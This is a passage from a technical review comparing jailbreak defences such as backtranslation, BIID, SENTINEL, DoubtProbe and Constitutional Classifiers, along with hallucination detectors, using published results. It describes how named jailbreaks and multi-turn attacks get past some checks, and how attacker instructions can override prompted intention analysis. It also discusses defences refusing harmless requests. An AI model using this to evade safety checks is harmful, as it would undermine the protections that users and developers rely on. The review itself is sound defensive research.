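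Responses in cipher are harder to handle. A cautious developer could withhold any response the backward model can't interpret, but that might also block harmless code or text in a rare language.

Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and the others are small models, and results on the leading systems are scarce. In *PandaGuard*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested defences on 49 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They list backtranslation as a defence and cite the original paper, but they describe it as translating text "across languages" and group it with defences that change the prompt. They may have tested something else, so we can't use their results to judge how well the refusal test works.

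Without defences, Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o gave a response with the maximum harmfulness rating in fewer than 3% of attempts, compared with more than 20% for DeepSeek-R1. When a model already resists nearly all the attacks in a test, a further check can stop only the few that still succeed, but it can still refuse harmless queries.

Shen and colleagues also compared ways of judging an attack. One judge looked for refusal phrases at the start of the response, using a list much like the one in backtranslation, and the others were language models that rated harm. The phrase judge's agreement with the others was only 0.07 to 0.13 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Phrase matching is therefore a poor way to tell whether a response is harmful. Backtranslation relies on it for the easier task of detecting refusals, but the results on Llama 3.1 raise doubts about that too.

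### Several queries and a separate filter

The variant by Yerram and colleagues relies on a separate input filter instead of the target model's refusals. The filter reads both the original query and the reconstructed ones.

1. The filter reads the user's query and blocks it if it looks harmful.
2. If the query passes, the target model writes a response.
3. A backward model generates several queries that could have led to that response.
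4. The filter reads each of them. If it blocks more than a set number, the system withholds the response.

The method can only add to what the filter already blocks, so it misses no more harmful requests than the filter alone and raises at least as many false alarms. Unlike backtranslation, it doesn't need the single most harmful request, because one strange reconstruction among several won't trigger the alarm.

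Suppose the backward model writes ten queries, and the filter blocks each with probability 0.5 if the response is harmful and 0.05 if it isn't. If the queries are independent, the filter will block more than two of the ten in 95% of harmful cases but only about 1% of harmless ones. Requiring more than four blocked queries almost eliminates false alarms, but reduces the share of harmful cases caught to 62%.

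### How much the backward step added to the filter

The researchers used GPT-3.5 as the filter and tested the method only on harmful questions it missed. Some came from a set of 43 questions that human annotators had marked as harmful, and the filter missed 11 of these. The others came from 1,037 questions and answers produced by jailbreak attacks in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. A GPT-4 judge that read both the question and the answer classed 472 of them as harmful, and the filter missed 72 of those.

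These sets of 11 and 72 questions contain only harmful cases that the filter misses, so its false negative rate on them is necessarily 100%. The researchers measured false alarms with about 50 ordinary harmless questions and a similar number of harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as requests for a political cartoon about gun violence.

The table gives the results in percent for an ordinary model with a prompt (TRLM-Fo) and for the reverse-trained model (TRLM-Ba), both without instruction tuning. The system withholds a response when the number of blocked queries exceeds the threshold.

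| Backward model | Threshold | Missed: annotated questions | Missed: jailbreaks | False alarms: dangerous-sounding | False alarms: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRLM-Fo | 2 | 0 | 36 | 17 | 2 |
| TRLM-Fo | 4 | 36 | 56 | 12 | 0 |
| TRLM-Fo | 6 | 45 | 71 | 6 | 0 |
| TRLM-Ba | 2 | 18 | 53 | 0 | 8 |
| TRLM-Ba | 4 | 27 | 65 | 0 | 2 |
| TRLM-Ba | 6 | 27 | 69 | 0 | 2 |

With a threshold of 4, TRLM-Ba caught 8 of the 11 annotated questions and 25 of the 72 jailbreaks, with one false alarm on the ordinary questions and none on the dangerous-sounding ones. Across all harmful cases, including those the filter had already caught, the share missed fell from 26% to 7% for annotated questions and from 15% to 10% for jailbreaks. That is a useful gain for so few false alarms, but most of the jailbreaks that had fooled the filter still got through.

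Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, didn't help. At every threshold, both instruction-tuned versions missed more jailbreaks than the versions in the table.

Yerram and colleagues conclude that TRLM-Ba clearly outperforms the other versions, but this depends on which false alarms matter. TRLM-Fo with a threshold of 4 caught 32 of the 72 jailbreaks, and TRLM-Ba with a threshold of 2 caught 34. TRLM-Fo wrongly flagged 12% of the dangerous-sounding questions and none of the ordinary ones, while TRLM-Ba wrongly flagged 8% of the ordinary questions and none of the dangerous-sounding ones. Most questions people ask are ordinary, so TRLM-Fo might cause fewer false alarms in practice. The 8% is only four questions, though, and flagging ordinary questions more often than dangerous-sounding ones is odd for a safety check.

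The results also suggest that generating more queries has limited value. TRLM-Ba still caught 22 of the 34 jailbreaks when the threshold was raised from 2 to 6. If the queries were as independent as in the example with ten, the higher threshold would have eliminated most of the detections. The filter evidently blocked most of the queries generated from some responses and very few of those from others. When the purpose of a response isn't clear from its text, or the filter doesn't classify that purpose as harmful, additional queries tend to fail in the same way.

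Some of the missed jailbreaks may not have been harmful. The GPT-4 judge that selected them also classed 19% of the harmless questions in the annotated set as harmful. If it made similar mistakes on the jailbreaks, some of the 72 were harmless, and letting those through was correct.

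## Does judging the request and the response together stop more attacks?

Backtranslation infers the user's request from a single response, so it can miss harm spread across several responses. A later defence, Bidirectional Intention Inference Defense (BIID), also checks the request before the model answers. It stopped nearly every attack in its published tests, including some that took several messages, but those tests don't show how much inferring the request from the response contributed.

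### Harm spread over a conversation

In a multi-turn jailbreak, a user works towards a harmful answer over several messages, each of which may look harmless. Suppose a contestant in the film quiz plays twenty questions with the model. The model answers only "yes" or "no", but after enough questions the contestant can name the cast. A backward step given only the last "yes" can't infer the question, let alone the contestant's goal.

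In *SoK*, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 attack methods of this kind and argue that checking single messages can't be sufficient. Some attacks are visible only in the whole conversation, and others only across several conversations. Yet *SpecGuard* (2026) points out that guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, have traditionally judged one message at a time.

### How BIID works

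The method comes from Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional Intention Inference Enhances LLMs’ Defense Against Multi-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*. It has four steps.

1. A checking model reads the user's latest message, states the intention behind it and decides whether to refuse. If it decides to refuse, the process stops here.
2. Otherwise, the protected model writes a response, using the whole conversation so far.
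3. The checking model reads the response, infers what the user was probably trying to get and decides again.
4. The user receives the response only if both decisions allow it.

If C is the checking model, the two checks at turn t are

(I₁, d₁) = C(Qₜ) and (I₂, d₂) = C(Aₜ)

where I is the inferred intention and d is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Neither check includes the earlier conversation, which can affect the second one only through the response.

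Backtranslation depends on the protected model refusing the reconstructed query, but in BIID the checking model gives the verdict itself. BIID therefore doesn't need the list of refusal phrases, and that list may be why backtranslation helped Llama 3.1 so little. The checking model can also block a request that the protected model would answer. However, it has to judge harm well, and Vicuna, for example, didn't.

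### Results against ten attacks

Tong and colleagues tested BIID on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B. They applied ten attacks, two of them multi-turn, to harmful requests from two standard collections, JailbreakBench and HarmBench. GPT-4o judged whether each attack succeeded. The table shows the average success rate of the ten attacks, in percent, for the two Llama models. The best competing method was Self-Defense, in which a model examines a response for harm.

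| Requests | Protected model | No defence | Self-Defense | BIID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 27.5 | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| JailbreakBench | Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3 | 4.9 | 0.7 |
| HarmBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 26.8 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| HarmBench | Llama 3.3 70B | 33.9 | 9.4 | 1.6 |

On JailbreakBench with the 8B model, BIID reduced the success rate of RandomSearch from 87% to 0%. It also reduced the success rate of ActorAttack, a multi-turn attack, from 47% without a defence to 0%. With each of the competing defences, ActorAttack still succeeded at least 23% of the time.

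Backtranslation wasn't among the seven competing defences, although Tong and colleagues cite it. The closest available comparison is the test by Zhao and colleagues, in which backtranslation stopped 18% of the otherwise successful attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. BIID stopped about 98% on JailbreakBench. The two studies used different attacks and judges, but those differences alone seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

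### What the conversation tests measure

The researchers also used three sets of multi-turn conversations. The hardest was MHJ, which *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes as 537 jailbreak conversations written by people. On the 144 conversations that Tong and colleagues took from it, attacks succeeded 43% to 58% of the time without a defence, depending on the model, and 8% to 19% with the best competing defence. With BIID, two of the 144 attacks succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B, one against Qwen3 and none against Llama 3.3 70B.

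BIID had no clear lead on the other two sets, SafeDialBench and CoSafe. Attacks there succeeded at most 16% of the time without any defence, and the best competing defence was always within one or two conversations of BIID.

BIID's two checks on single messages work well on conversations partly because they run at every turn, so one revealing message is enough to stop the attack. Another reason is that Tong and colleagues count an attack as successful only if a single response achieves the harmful aim. The game of twenty questions wouldn't count, because no single "yes" reveals the cast. The results therefore show that BIID can find a harmful message within a conversation, but not that it can detect harm spread across many harmless messages. The conversations in MHJ are also older than BIID, so nobody wrote them to get past its checks.

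Checking every message also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of the two checks wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and the errors are independent, a harmless conversation with 20 user messages has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm. *TRACE* (2026) describes over-refusal as especially acute in conversations, because a model should still answer harmless messages when others are hostile.

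Some newer defences read more than one message. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) gives the full conversation to a model that infers the user's intention. *SpecGuard* mentions SafeDream, which adds up a safety estimate across turns. A backward step could similarly infer one overall request from all the responses together, but the twenty questions would still defeat it unless it also read the user's messages.

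### How much does the backward step add?

Tong and colleagues show which of BIID's two checks caught each attack, but they don't report the obvious experiment of removing one check and running the tests again.

The forward check caught most of the undisguised requests and most attempts by four attacks, including RandomSearch and ActorAttack. BIID's strongest multi-turn result on JailbreakBench therefore came mainly from reading the request. But the forward check runs first, and the backward check might have caught many of the same attempts.

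The best evidence that the backward check stops attacks the forward check misses comes from AIM and BetterDAN, two published prompt templates. Attacks using these templates largely got past the forward check, but the backward check blocked most of them. On JailbreakBench, BetterDAN succeeded against Llama 3.3 70B 90% of the time without a defence and 1% of the time with BIID.

Neither check flagged many PAIR and Crescendo attempts, but the resulting responses were mostly harmless. Even without a defence, these two attacks succeeded only 18% and 23% of the time against the 8B model on JailbreakBench. A good defence should let a harmless response through, even if the user wanted a harmful one.

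The effect on ordinary use is less clear. Tong and colleagues compared the protected and unprotected versions of Llama 3.1 8B on AlpacaEval and report that BIID kept most of the model's usefulness while Self-Defense lost a lot, but they show this only in a chart. They didn't separately test harmless requests that sound dangerous, which backtranslation often refused. BIID refuses if either check flags a problem, so it raises at least as many false alarms as the worse check would alone.

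### Inferring the intention from the request alone

In *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested a predecessor of BIID's forward step on eight models that are now old. Their method, Intention Analysis, first has the model state the essential intention of the user's query, with attention to safety, ethics and legality. The model then answers the query using that statement and an instruction to follow its safety policy, but the method does not check the answer afterwards.

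On Vicuna-7B, Intention Analysis reduced the average success rate of five attacks from 79.0% to 2.9%. Asking the same model whether the query was harmful reduced it only to 48.6%. But for four of the five attacks, the researchers judged harm by phrase matching, which is unreliable.

A model can recognise a harmful intention and still comply. MPT-30B identified nearly every intention in one set of attacks but gave a harmful answer to 19% of those attacks. BIID should help with such models because it adds an explicit decision to refuse or allow, so a model that recognises a harmful intention can no longer simply answer anyway.

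The inferred intention may not matter much. When Zhang and colleagues replaced every intention with a placeholder or random tokens, the attack success rate rose but stayed below 10%, still far lower than without the defence. The extra safety instructions must therefore account for much of the reduction. The same could be true of BIID, and testing a version that kept both decisions but left out the inferred intentions would help to find out.

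Intention Analysis also made some models less helpful. On AlpacaEval, the win rate fell from 78.8% to 69.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 86.4% to 78.6% for DeepSeek 67B, although it rose slightly for Vicuna-13B. Losses of eight or nine points are large enough to matter, though Zhang and colleagues say that the method doesn't significantly compromise helpfulness.

*SAID* (2025) adds a step closer to a refusal test. It extracts one or more short intentions from the prompt, tests the model's reaction to each, and rejects the prompt if any proves unsafe. It works forwards throughout, so its success depends on finding the real request in text the attacker wrote.

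### When the prompt overrides the check

Chen and colleagues argue that prompted intention analysis is fragile because the model has to read the attacker's instructions to analyse them, and may follow them instead. In one of their examples, the model was supposed to state only the intention in the first stage, but it also wrote the harmful text. It refused in the second stage, so a system that hid the first stage's output would have kept the harmful text from the user. In another example, which used a single-stage version of the method, the model complied with the attacker's request.

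BIID's forward check has the same weakness, which may be why AIM and BetterDAN got past it. The backward check is less vulnerable because it reads only the response.

BIID never compares the request with the response, although each can help explain the other. *SafeBehavior* (2025) has a model compare their apparent purposes. There is also some evidence from trained classifiers that reading both together helps. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.2 times fewer serious vulnerabilities per attempt with one classifier that read responses in the context of their prompts than with separate classifiers for prompts and responses. The single classifier used about 50% more compute.

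### Matching the request with the response

SENTINEL, a method by Chen and colleagues, compares a prompt with its response without asking a model to describe the user's intention. It treats the parts of the prompt closest in meaning to the response as the parts the model is actually answering.

1. After every ten tokens of the response, up to ten times, a program divides the prompt and the response so far into overlapping passages of 5, 10 and 15 tokens. It represents each passage by a vector taken from the model's last layer.
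2. It gives each prompt passage a weight p and each response passage a weight q, with high weights for passages that match across the two texts.
3. It scores each token by the average weight of the passages that contain it, then removes low-scoring tokens. Five different cut-offs give five shortened texts, and the program keeps two that differ from each other.
4. The model reads these two texts, and the program measures how far its internal activations point in the "refusal direction", which separates harmful requests from harmless ones.
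5. If the average is more than two standard deviations above the mean for harmless prompts, the program stops the response and adds a refusal.

The last two steps resemble the refusal test, but the program measures the model's internal tendency to refuse instead of checking for a written refusal.

To choose the weights in step 2, the program minimises

Σ pᵢqⱼ d(xᵢ, yⱼ) − α [Σ pᵢpₖ d(xᵢ, xₖ) + Σ qⱼqₗ d(yⱼ, yₗ)]

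where x and y are the prompt and response passages, d is the squared distance between their vectors, and each set of weights adds up to 1. The first sum favours matching passages. The part in brackets rewards variety, so that the weight doesn't all go to one pair, and α is 0.25.

Suppose a contestant hides a request for the cast of *Casablanca* in a long story. Two prompt passages mention the cast. They are 0.2 and 0.3 from the only response passage, and 0.4 from each other. A third passage, about the weather, is 1.8 from the response passage and 1.6 from the other two. With α = 0, the closest passage gets all the weight. With α = 0.25, the two cast passages get 75% and 25% and the weather passage still gets nothing, so the shortened text keeps more of the request and still leaves out the story.

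### How well SENTINEL works

Chen and colleagues tested SENTINEL on four older models with seven attacks and 300 cases per attack. They also measured refusals on questions from OR-Bench that sound dangerous but are harmless. The table shows percentages, with attack success averaged over the seven attacks.

| Protected model | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: SENTINEL | Harmless OR-Bench questions refused: no defence | Harmless OR-Bench questions refused: SENTINEL |
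|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.4 | 2.4 | 15.8 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.4 | 1.9 | 7.4 | 29.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.5 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 24.7 |
| Vicuna 7B | 54.4 | 4.4 | 5.3 | 20.8 |

SENTINEL made the models refuse 15 to 23 percentage points more of the harmless questions in OR-Bench, and it raised the refusal rate on more ordinary queries from under 1% to between 1.6% and 3.1%. Chen and colleagues describe this over-refusal as low, which is fair only in comparison with similarly strong defences. With one of these, Circuit Breakers, Llama 3 8B refused 49% of the OR-Bench questions and Mistral refused 68%.

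A separate comparison supports the criticism of prompted analysis. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average success rate of six attacks was 2.6% with SENTINEL, 5.9% with two-stage Intention Analysis and 12.4% with the single-stage version. Most of the difference between SENTINEL and the two-stage version came from AutoDAN and GPTFuzz, which succeeded about 9% of the time against the two-stage version and less than 1% against SENTINEL. The two-stage version was slightly better against two simpler attacks.

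The researchers also simulated an attacker with full access to Vicuna who tried to mislead the matching step. The attacker could push the scores for the real request's words below those for the rest of the prompt, but the responses then tended to drift off topic. When the attacker also forced the response to stay on topic, the matching step again identified the request's words, with an AUROC of about 0.95. The attack success rate was below 7% in every case.

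This supports the idea behind backward checks, that a useful harmful response tends to reveal what the attacker wanted. But SENTINEL needs access to a model's activations, so someone who uses a model through a company's interface can't add it. Chen and colleagues also tested it only on single prompts, so how well it works on conversations is unknown.

### Rebuilding the request from a summary

*DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also reconstructs the request, but from a summary of the request rather than from the response. (This is a different group from the Yin and colleagues who built LEDOM.) One model breaks the prompt down into a structured summary, and a second model reconstructs the request from that summary alone. A third compares the result with the original and blocks the prompt if important content is missing. Meanwhile, a separate check judges the original prompt directly,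 and either check can block it.

The idea is that a summary tends to leave out part of a disguised request. If a contestant scattered a request for a film's cast through the clues of a crossword, the summary might mention only a crossword about films. The rebuilt request would then leave out the cast, and the mismatch would flag the request even though no model had understood the trick. Yin and colleagues prove that if two prompts have the same summary, no reconstruction can reliably recover what distinguishes them. The proof doesn't show that jailbreaks lose more in the summary than harmless prompts do, so evidence for that has to come from experiments.

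Unlike the BIID paper, *DoubtProbe* reports results for each check running alone. The table shows attack success rates on Qwen2.5 72B, in percent, both averaged over nine sets of attacks and separately for three of them. The last column is the false alarm rate, averaged over AlpacaEval and OR-Bench.

| Defence | All attacks | DAN | PAIR | CodeAttack | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 | 42.8 | 45.1 | 15.2 | 0.1 |
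| Reconstruction only | 10.8 | 42.3 | 34.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Direct judgment only | 6.0 | 32.6 | 4.9 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| Both | 3.3 | 24.9 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 |

The two checks catch different attacks. Reconstruction stopped nearly all CodeAttack attempts, while direct judgment was far better against PAIR. Together they raised few false alarms on average, even though half of that average comes from harmless questions that sound dangerous.

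The result on DAN is odd, however, because reconstruction alone lowered its success rate by only 0.5 points. Adding reconstruction to direct judgment should therefore have left the rate at about 32%, not 24.9%. Random variation between runs may explain some of the difference.

Those tests used fixed prompts. When attackers could adapt their prompts to the defended system, the success rate over 100 requests was 4% for LLM-Fuzzer, 10% for PAIR and 22% for a version of AutoDAN.

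## What does the check cost, and how does it compare with other detectors?

Jailbreak defences and hallucination detectors both take extra computing and time, and both raise false alarms. Most messages that a jailbreak defence checks are harmless, so these drawbacks mostly affect users who did nothing wrong. A hallucination detector likewise has to check true answers as well as false ones.

### Counting the calls

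A language model can read many tokens at once but writes them one at a time, so how long a call takes depends mainly on how much the model writes. In this table, a short call is one where the model writes a query, a verdict or a few words, and a full generation is one where it writes something about as long as an ordinary response. The counts are based on each method's steps and exclude the original response.

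| Method | Extra short calls | Extra full generations |
|---|---|---|
| InterrogateLLM, three models, K = 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Trace inversion | 3 | 0 |
| SelfCheckGPT, 20 samples | 20 per sentence | 20 |
| SAC3, ten rewordings, no verifier | about 21 | 10 |
| SAC3 with a verifier | about 32 | 21 |
| Inv-Entropy, ten versions of the query | up to 9 | about 50 |
| FOBAR, two candidate answers, one hidden number | 0 | 59 |
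| Backtranslation | 1 | 1 |
| Backtranslation, second answer cut short | 2 | 0 |
| BIID, for each user message | 2 | 0 |

InterrogateLLM makes many calls, but each one generates only a question. Yehuda and colleagues report that one round of reconstructions by all three models took up to 2 seconds on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Five rounds in a row would take up to 10 seconds, though they could run in parallel with enough hardware.

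With the temperature held constant, going from one round to five raised the AUROC on films by only 0.005 to 0.019, depending on which model wrote the responses. A single round of three reconstructions, one from each model, gives most of the benefit with a fifth of the computation.

### How long backtranslation takes

Wang and colleagues timed backtranslation and other defences with Vicuna 13B on a single A6000 GPU, with outputs capped at 300 tokens. The table gives the average seconds per prompt. The attack prompts came from GCG, and the last column gives the defence success rate against them.

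| Defence | Harmless prompts | Attack prompts | Defence success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.56 | 53.84 | 8% |
| Paraphrase | 45.42 | 31.69 | 84% |
| Backtranslation, second answer cut after 20 tokens | 49.86 | 61.70 | 96% |
| Self-rating | 65.84 | 82.37 | 30% |
| Backtranslation | 86.91 | 78.22 | 98% |
| SmoothLLM | 128.12 | 88.17 | 92% |

On harmless prompts, the full version of backtranslation takes about twice as long as using no defence. Most of the extra time goes to generating the target model's answer to the reconstructed query. The system only checks whether that answer is a refusal, and models usually refuse in their opening words, so it can stop the answer after 20 tokens. This cuts the extra time from 45 seconds to 8.

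The defence success rate fell from 98% to 96%, meaning one more attack out of 50 succeeded. A shorter check could miss a refusal that comes after a long polite opening, but a difference of one attack could also be due to chance.

The full version adds less time on attacks than on harmless prompts, probably because the second answer to an attack is often a brief refusal. Short refusals would also explain why the system ran faster with paraphrasing than with no defence.

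The times in seconds are specific to an old model on one graphics processor, so the ratios are more useful, though they depend on the length of the response. For a response of several thousand tokens, the full version would still roughly double the amount of text the model writes, while the early-stopping version would add proportionally less than it did here.

If a model reasons before it answers, its first 20 tokens may contain only reasoning, so the system would have to wait for the answer to begin or turn reasoning off for this step.

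### Waiting for the first word

Chatbots usually stream their responses, showing the text as the model writes it. Backtranslation needs the finished response, so the system has to hold back the text until the check is over. In the timings above, the faster version adds only 20% to the total time, but the user would wait about 50 seconds for the first word instead of seeing it almost at once.

A hallucination check can avoid this delay by showing the response immediately and adding a warning later if needed. That doesn't work for a jailbreak, because the user would already have the harmful text. A system could instead run the backward step on the unfinished response every few sentences, but this adds calls, and the opening sentences may not reveal what the user wanted.

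Forward checks such as SelfCheckGPT and SAC3 may cause less delay than reconstructing a few queries, although they use more computing. Their extra answers depend only on the original query, so a system can generate them at the same time as the response.

### When most alarms are false

As a hypothetical example, suppose a service receives one million requests, and one in 1,000 is an attack. Its detector catches 95% of attacks and has a false alarm rate of 1%.

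The detector catches 950 of the 1,000 attacks, but it also wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless requests. Only 950 of its 10,940 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

In general, if r is the share of requests that are attacks, d the share of attacks detected and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

rd / (rd + (1 − r)f)

Detecting every attack would only raise the result from 8.7% to 9.1%. Reducing false alarms helps far more, as this table shows with the detection rate held at 95%.

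| Bad cases | False alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% | 950 | 500 | 66% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

The last row is closer to hallucination detection on difficult questions, where false answers are common. The same detector can therefore be useful for flagging doubtful facts but a nuisance as a jailbreak filter. A false alarm does little harm if it only sends the request to a second check, but more if it causes a legitimate request to be refused.

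Published tests of backward defences are too small to show whether the defences meet such strict limits. The quality scores on MT-Bench suggest that backtranslation refused 1–2% of ordinary prompts with its better target models, but that test has only 80 prompts. Even if a defence refused none of them, its actual false alarm rate could be as high as 3.7% (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 0.05% would take about 6,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

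### Reasoning can make a strict detector worse

Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more bad cases. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) found that letting a detector reason before its verdict can make this trade-off worse, even when reasoning improves overall accuracy.

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. With reasoning, it caught 76.9% of the unsafe texts at its normal threshold but also flagged 15.3% of the safe ones. When they tightened the threshold to allow at most 1% false alarms, it caught only 13.8%. Without reasoning, it caught 40.0% under the same limit.

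Reasoning pushes the scores towards 0 or 1, even when the verdict is wrong. In one case, the probability that a harmless text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. Once harmless texts score as high as the clearest harmful ones, no threshold can separate them.

Reasoning did help on a set of questions about COVID-19, where QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of hallucinations with reasoning and 26.6% without, again with at most 1% false alarms. Averaging the scores from the two modes raised the detection rate to 79.2%. The average matched or beat the better mode on most datasets, but it requires running the detector twice.

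Detection also depends on how the model expresses its confidence. Chegini and colleagues mainly used the probability of the verdict token. When they asked QwQ-32B to state its confidence as a number instead, it caught no unsafe texts on several datasets under the 1% limit. Models tend to reuse a few round numbers, which makes it impossible to set a precise threshold.

None of these detectors works backwards, but their results matter for any check that has to meet a strict limit. Backtranslation ends in either a refusal or an answer, so an operator can't simply raise a threshold to reach 1%. InterrogateLLM has an adjustable score, but its AUROC averages over every possible threshold, so it doesn't show how many hallucinations the method would catch under that limit.

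### A benchmark with no backward method

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 hallucination detectors on 17 datasets for question answering, summaries, mathematics, programming and the use of software tools. All the detectors scored the same responses, and GPT-4o-mini labelled each response by comparing it with reference answers. None of the 16 reconstructs the query, so the benchmark shows what backward methods have to compete with.

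The table gives results for Llama 3.2 3B. The times are for up to 100 examples and come from a separate test on four datasets, while the AUROC is the average over the full benchmark.

| Detector | What it uses | Extra tokens written per example | Seconds per 100 examples | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's own estimate | 3 | 11 | 0.58 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities of the response | 0 | 5 | 0.66 |
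| Self-evaluation | Probability that the model calls its answer false | 68 | 174 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy | Five more responses | 224 | 444 | 0.62 |
| SelfCheckGPT, embedding version | Five more responses | 224 | 444 | 0.69 |
| SAPLMA | Internal activations and labelled examples | 0 | 5 | 0.75 |
| MIND | Internal activations | 0 | 84 | 0.75 |

SelfCheckGPT took nearly 100 times as long as perplexity, and its AUROC was only 0.03 higher. The best detectors on this model used internal activations, but CCS, which also uses them, scored only 0.57.

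The number of tokens generated explains much of the difference in time. Five reconstructed queries of 20 tokens each would total 100 tokens, less than half the total for the five extra responses. As a rough estimate, a backward check with five attempts might therefore take around 200 seconds per 100 examples on this hardware. The time saved would be greater for long responses, since the queries would stay short.

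The benchmark lists a method called SAR at 5 seconds per 100 examples, but SAR needs the same five extra responses as SelfCheckGPT, so that time must leave out generating them. The AUROCs in the main results are also all at least 0.5, which suggests that the researchers chose the direction of each score after seeing which one worked better. That would make the weakest detectors look better than they are.

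### Comparing the question and answer inside the model

QAOD also compares an answer with its question, but inside the model and without reconstructing anything. Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, represent the question and the answer by vectors of activations, h_Q and h_A, taken from the last token of each. They then remove the part of the answer's vector that points in the same direction as the question's:

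v = h_A − (h_A · h_Q / ‖h_Q‖²) h_Q

For example, if h_Q is (2, 0) and h_A is (3, 1), the shared part is (3, 0) and v is (0, 1). The method computes v in several layers, keeps the most informative numbers and gives them to a small classifier trained on labelled answers. One version uses v alone, and the other adds the question's activations.

With Qwen3-14B, the check took 0.0126 seconds per question, about 2% of the 0.64 seconds needed to generate the answer. The version of the check that includes the question had an AUROC of 0.901 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.657 for SINdex, a method related to semantic entropy that needs ten sampled answers.

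The gap exists partly because SINdex doesn't learn from labelled answers. Yao and colleagues also tested QAOD on a subject it hadn't seen, by training it on general questions and then running it on the biomedical questions in BioASQ. The table shows the AUROC on BioASQ.

| Model | QAOD trained on biomedical questions | QAOD trained on general questions | SINdex, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.811 | 0.722 | 0.729 |
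| Llama 2 7B | 0.835 | 0.756 | 0.792 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.857 | 0.767 | 0.805 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.860 | 0.775 | 0.814 |

The first column uses the version with the question's activations, and the second uses v alone, which transferred better. QAOD's performance dropped much less on the new subject than that of other trained detectors, but SINdex beat it there on all four models. This is easy to miss because Yao and colleagues compare the transfer results only with other trained detectors.

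QAOD is an attractive choice for a developer who has labelled answers on the right subject and access to the model's activations, but InterrogateLLM works without either.

### Classifiers in deployed products

Anthropic protects its Claude models with Constitutional Classifiers, which are trained on synthetic examples based on written rules about what is allowed. The first version, which Sharma and colleagues described in 2025, used separate classifiers for prompts and responses. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, that version reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

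Those modest figures are for an updated version. Anthropic reported in February 2025 that the prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attacks but refused far too many harmless requests. The updated version showed similar resistance, but on synthetic tests.

The 2026 system reads each response together with its prompt, which catches more attacks but at first took 50% more compute. Cunningham and colleagues offset this increase by checking in two stages.

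1. A probe, a simple weighted sum of activations that the model has already computed, screens every exchange.
2. If the probe finds an exchange suspicious, a separate classifier reads it too, and the two scores together decide whether to block it.

Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it never refuses anything itself. An earlier design used a small classifier instead of the probe. The small classifier took about a third as much compute as the large one and sent about 10% of exchanges to it. The average compute per exchange was therefore about 1/3 + 1/10 = 0.43 of that needed to run the large classifier on everything.

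The final system adds about 1% to computing costs. During a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. It checks the response as the model writes it, so streaming can continue. By comparison, backtranslation with early stopping took 20% longer on harmless prompts and blocked streaming.

The flag rate is low partly because the classifiers in the study screen only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and few ordinary requests come close to those subjects. Backtranslation covers anything the target model would refuse, so it has many more opportunities for false alarms.

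There is limited evidence that the final system is safer than its predecessor, but much stronger evidence that it costs less. In 198,000 attempts against the final system, attackers found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that obtained detailed answers to most of the test questions. They had found five in 569,000 attempts against the design with the small classifier. At that rate, they would find an average of 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could easily be luck.

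A two-stage design could also reduce the compute needed for backtranslation. If a lightweight probe flagged 10% of exchanges for backtranslation, which added 20% to the compute for each, the average increase would be only 2%, plus the compute for the probe. Most users would see no delay. Backtranslation could remove some of the probe's false alarms, but it couldn't catch attacks that the probe had missed.

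### Which comparisons are fair

The fairest comparisons run every method on the same models and data, with the same judge. The backtranslation timings, the comparisons within OpenHalDet, and the test of InterrogateLLM by Deng and colleagues all do this, although Deng and colleagues were presenting a rival detector.

Scores from different studies are much less informative. In the test by Deng and colleagues, semantic entropy nearly matched InterrogateLLM's average AUROC of 0.71 to 0.74, but in OpenHalDet it averaged only 0.58 to 0.62 across the four main models. This difference of about 0.1 is larger than the gap between InterrogateLLM's average and SelfCheckGPT's 0.69 in OpenHalDet, so that gap doesn't show whether InterrogateLLM or SelfCheckGPT is better.

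Even the labels differ. OpenHalDet leaves out "I don't know" answers, which Deng and colleagues count as truthful.

Jailbreak studies have less in common still.

| | Backtranslation | BIID | Constitutional Classifiers++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 50 on varied subjects | Two standard collections on varied subjects | Eight questions about weapons |
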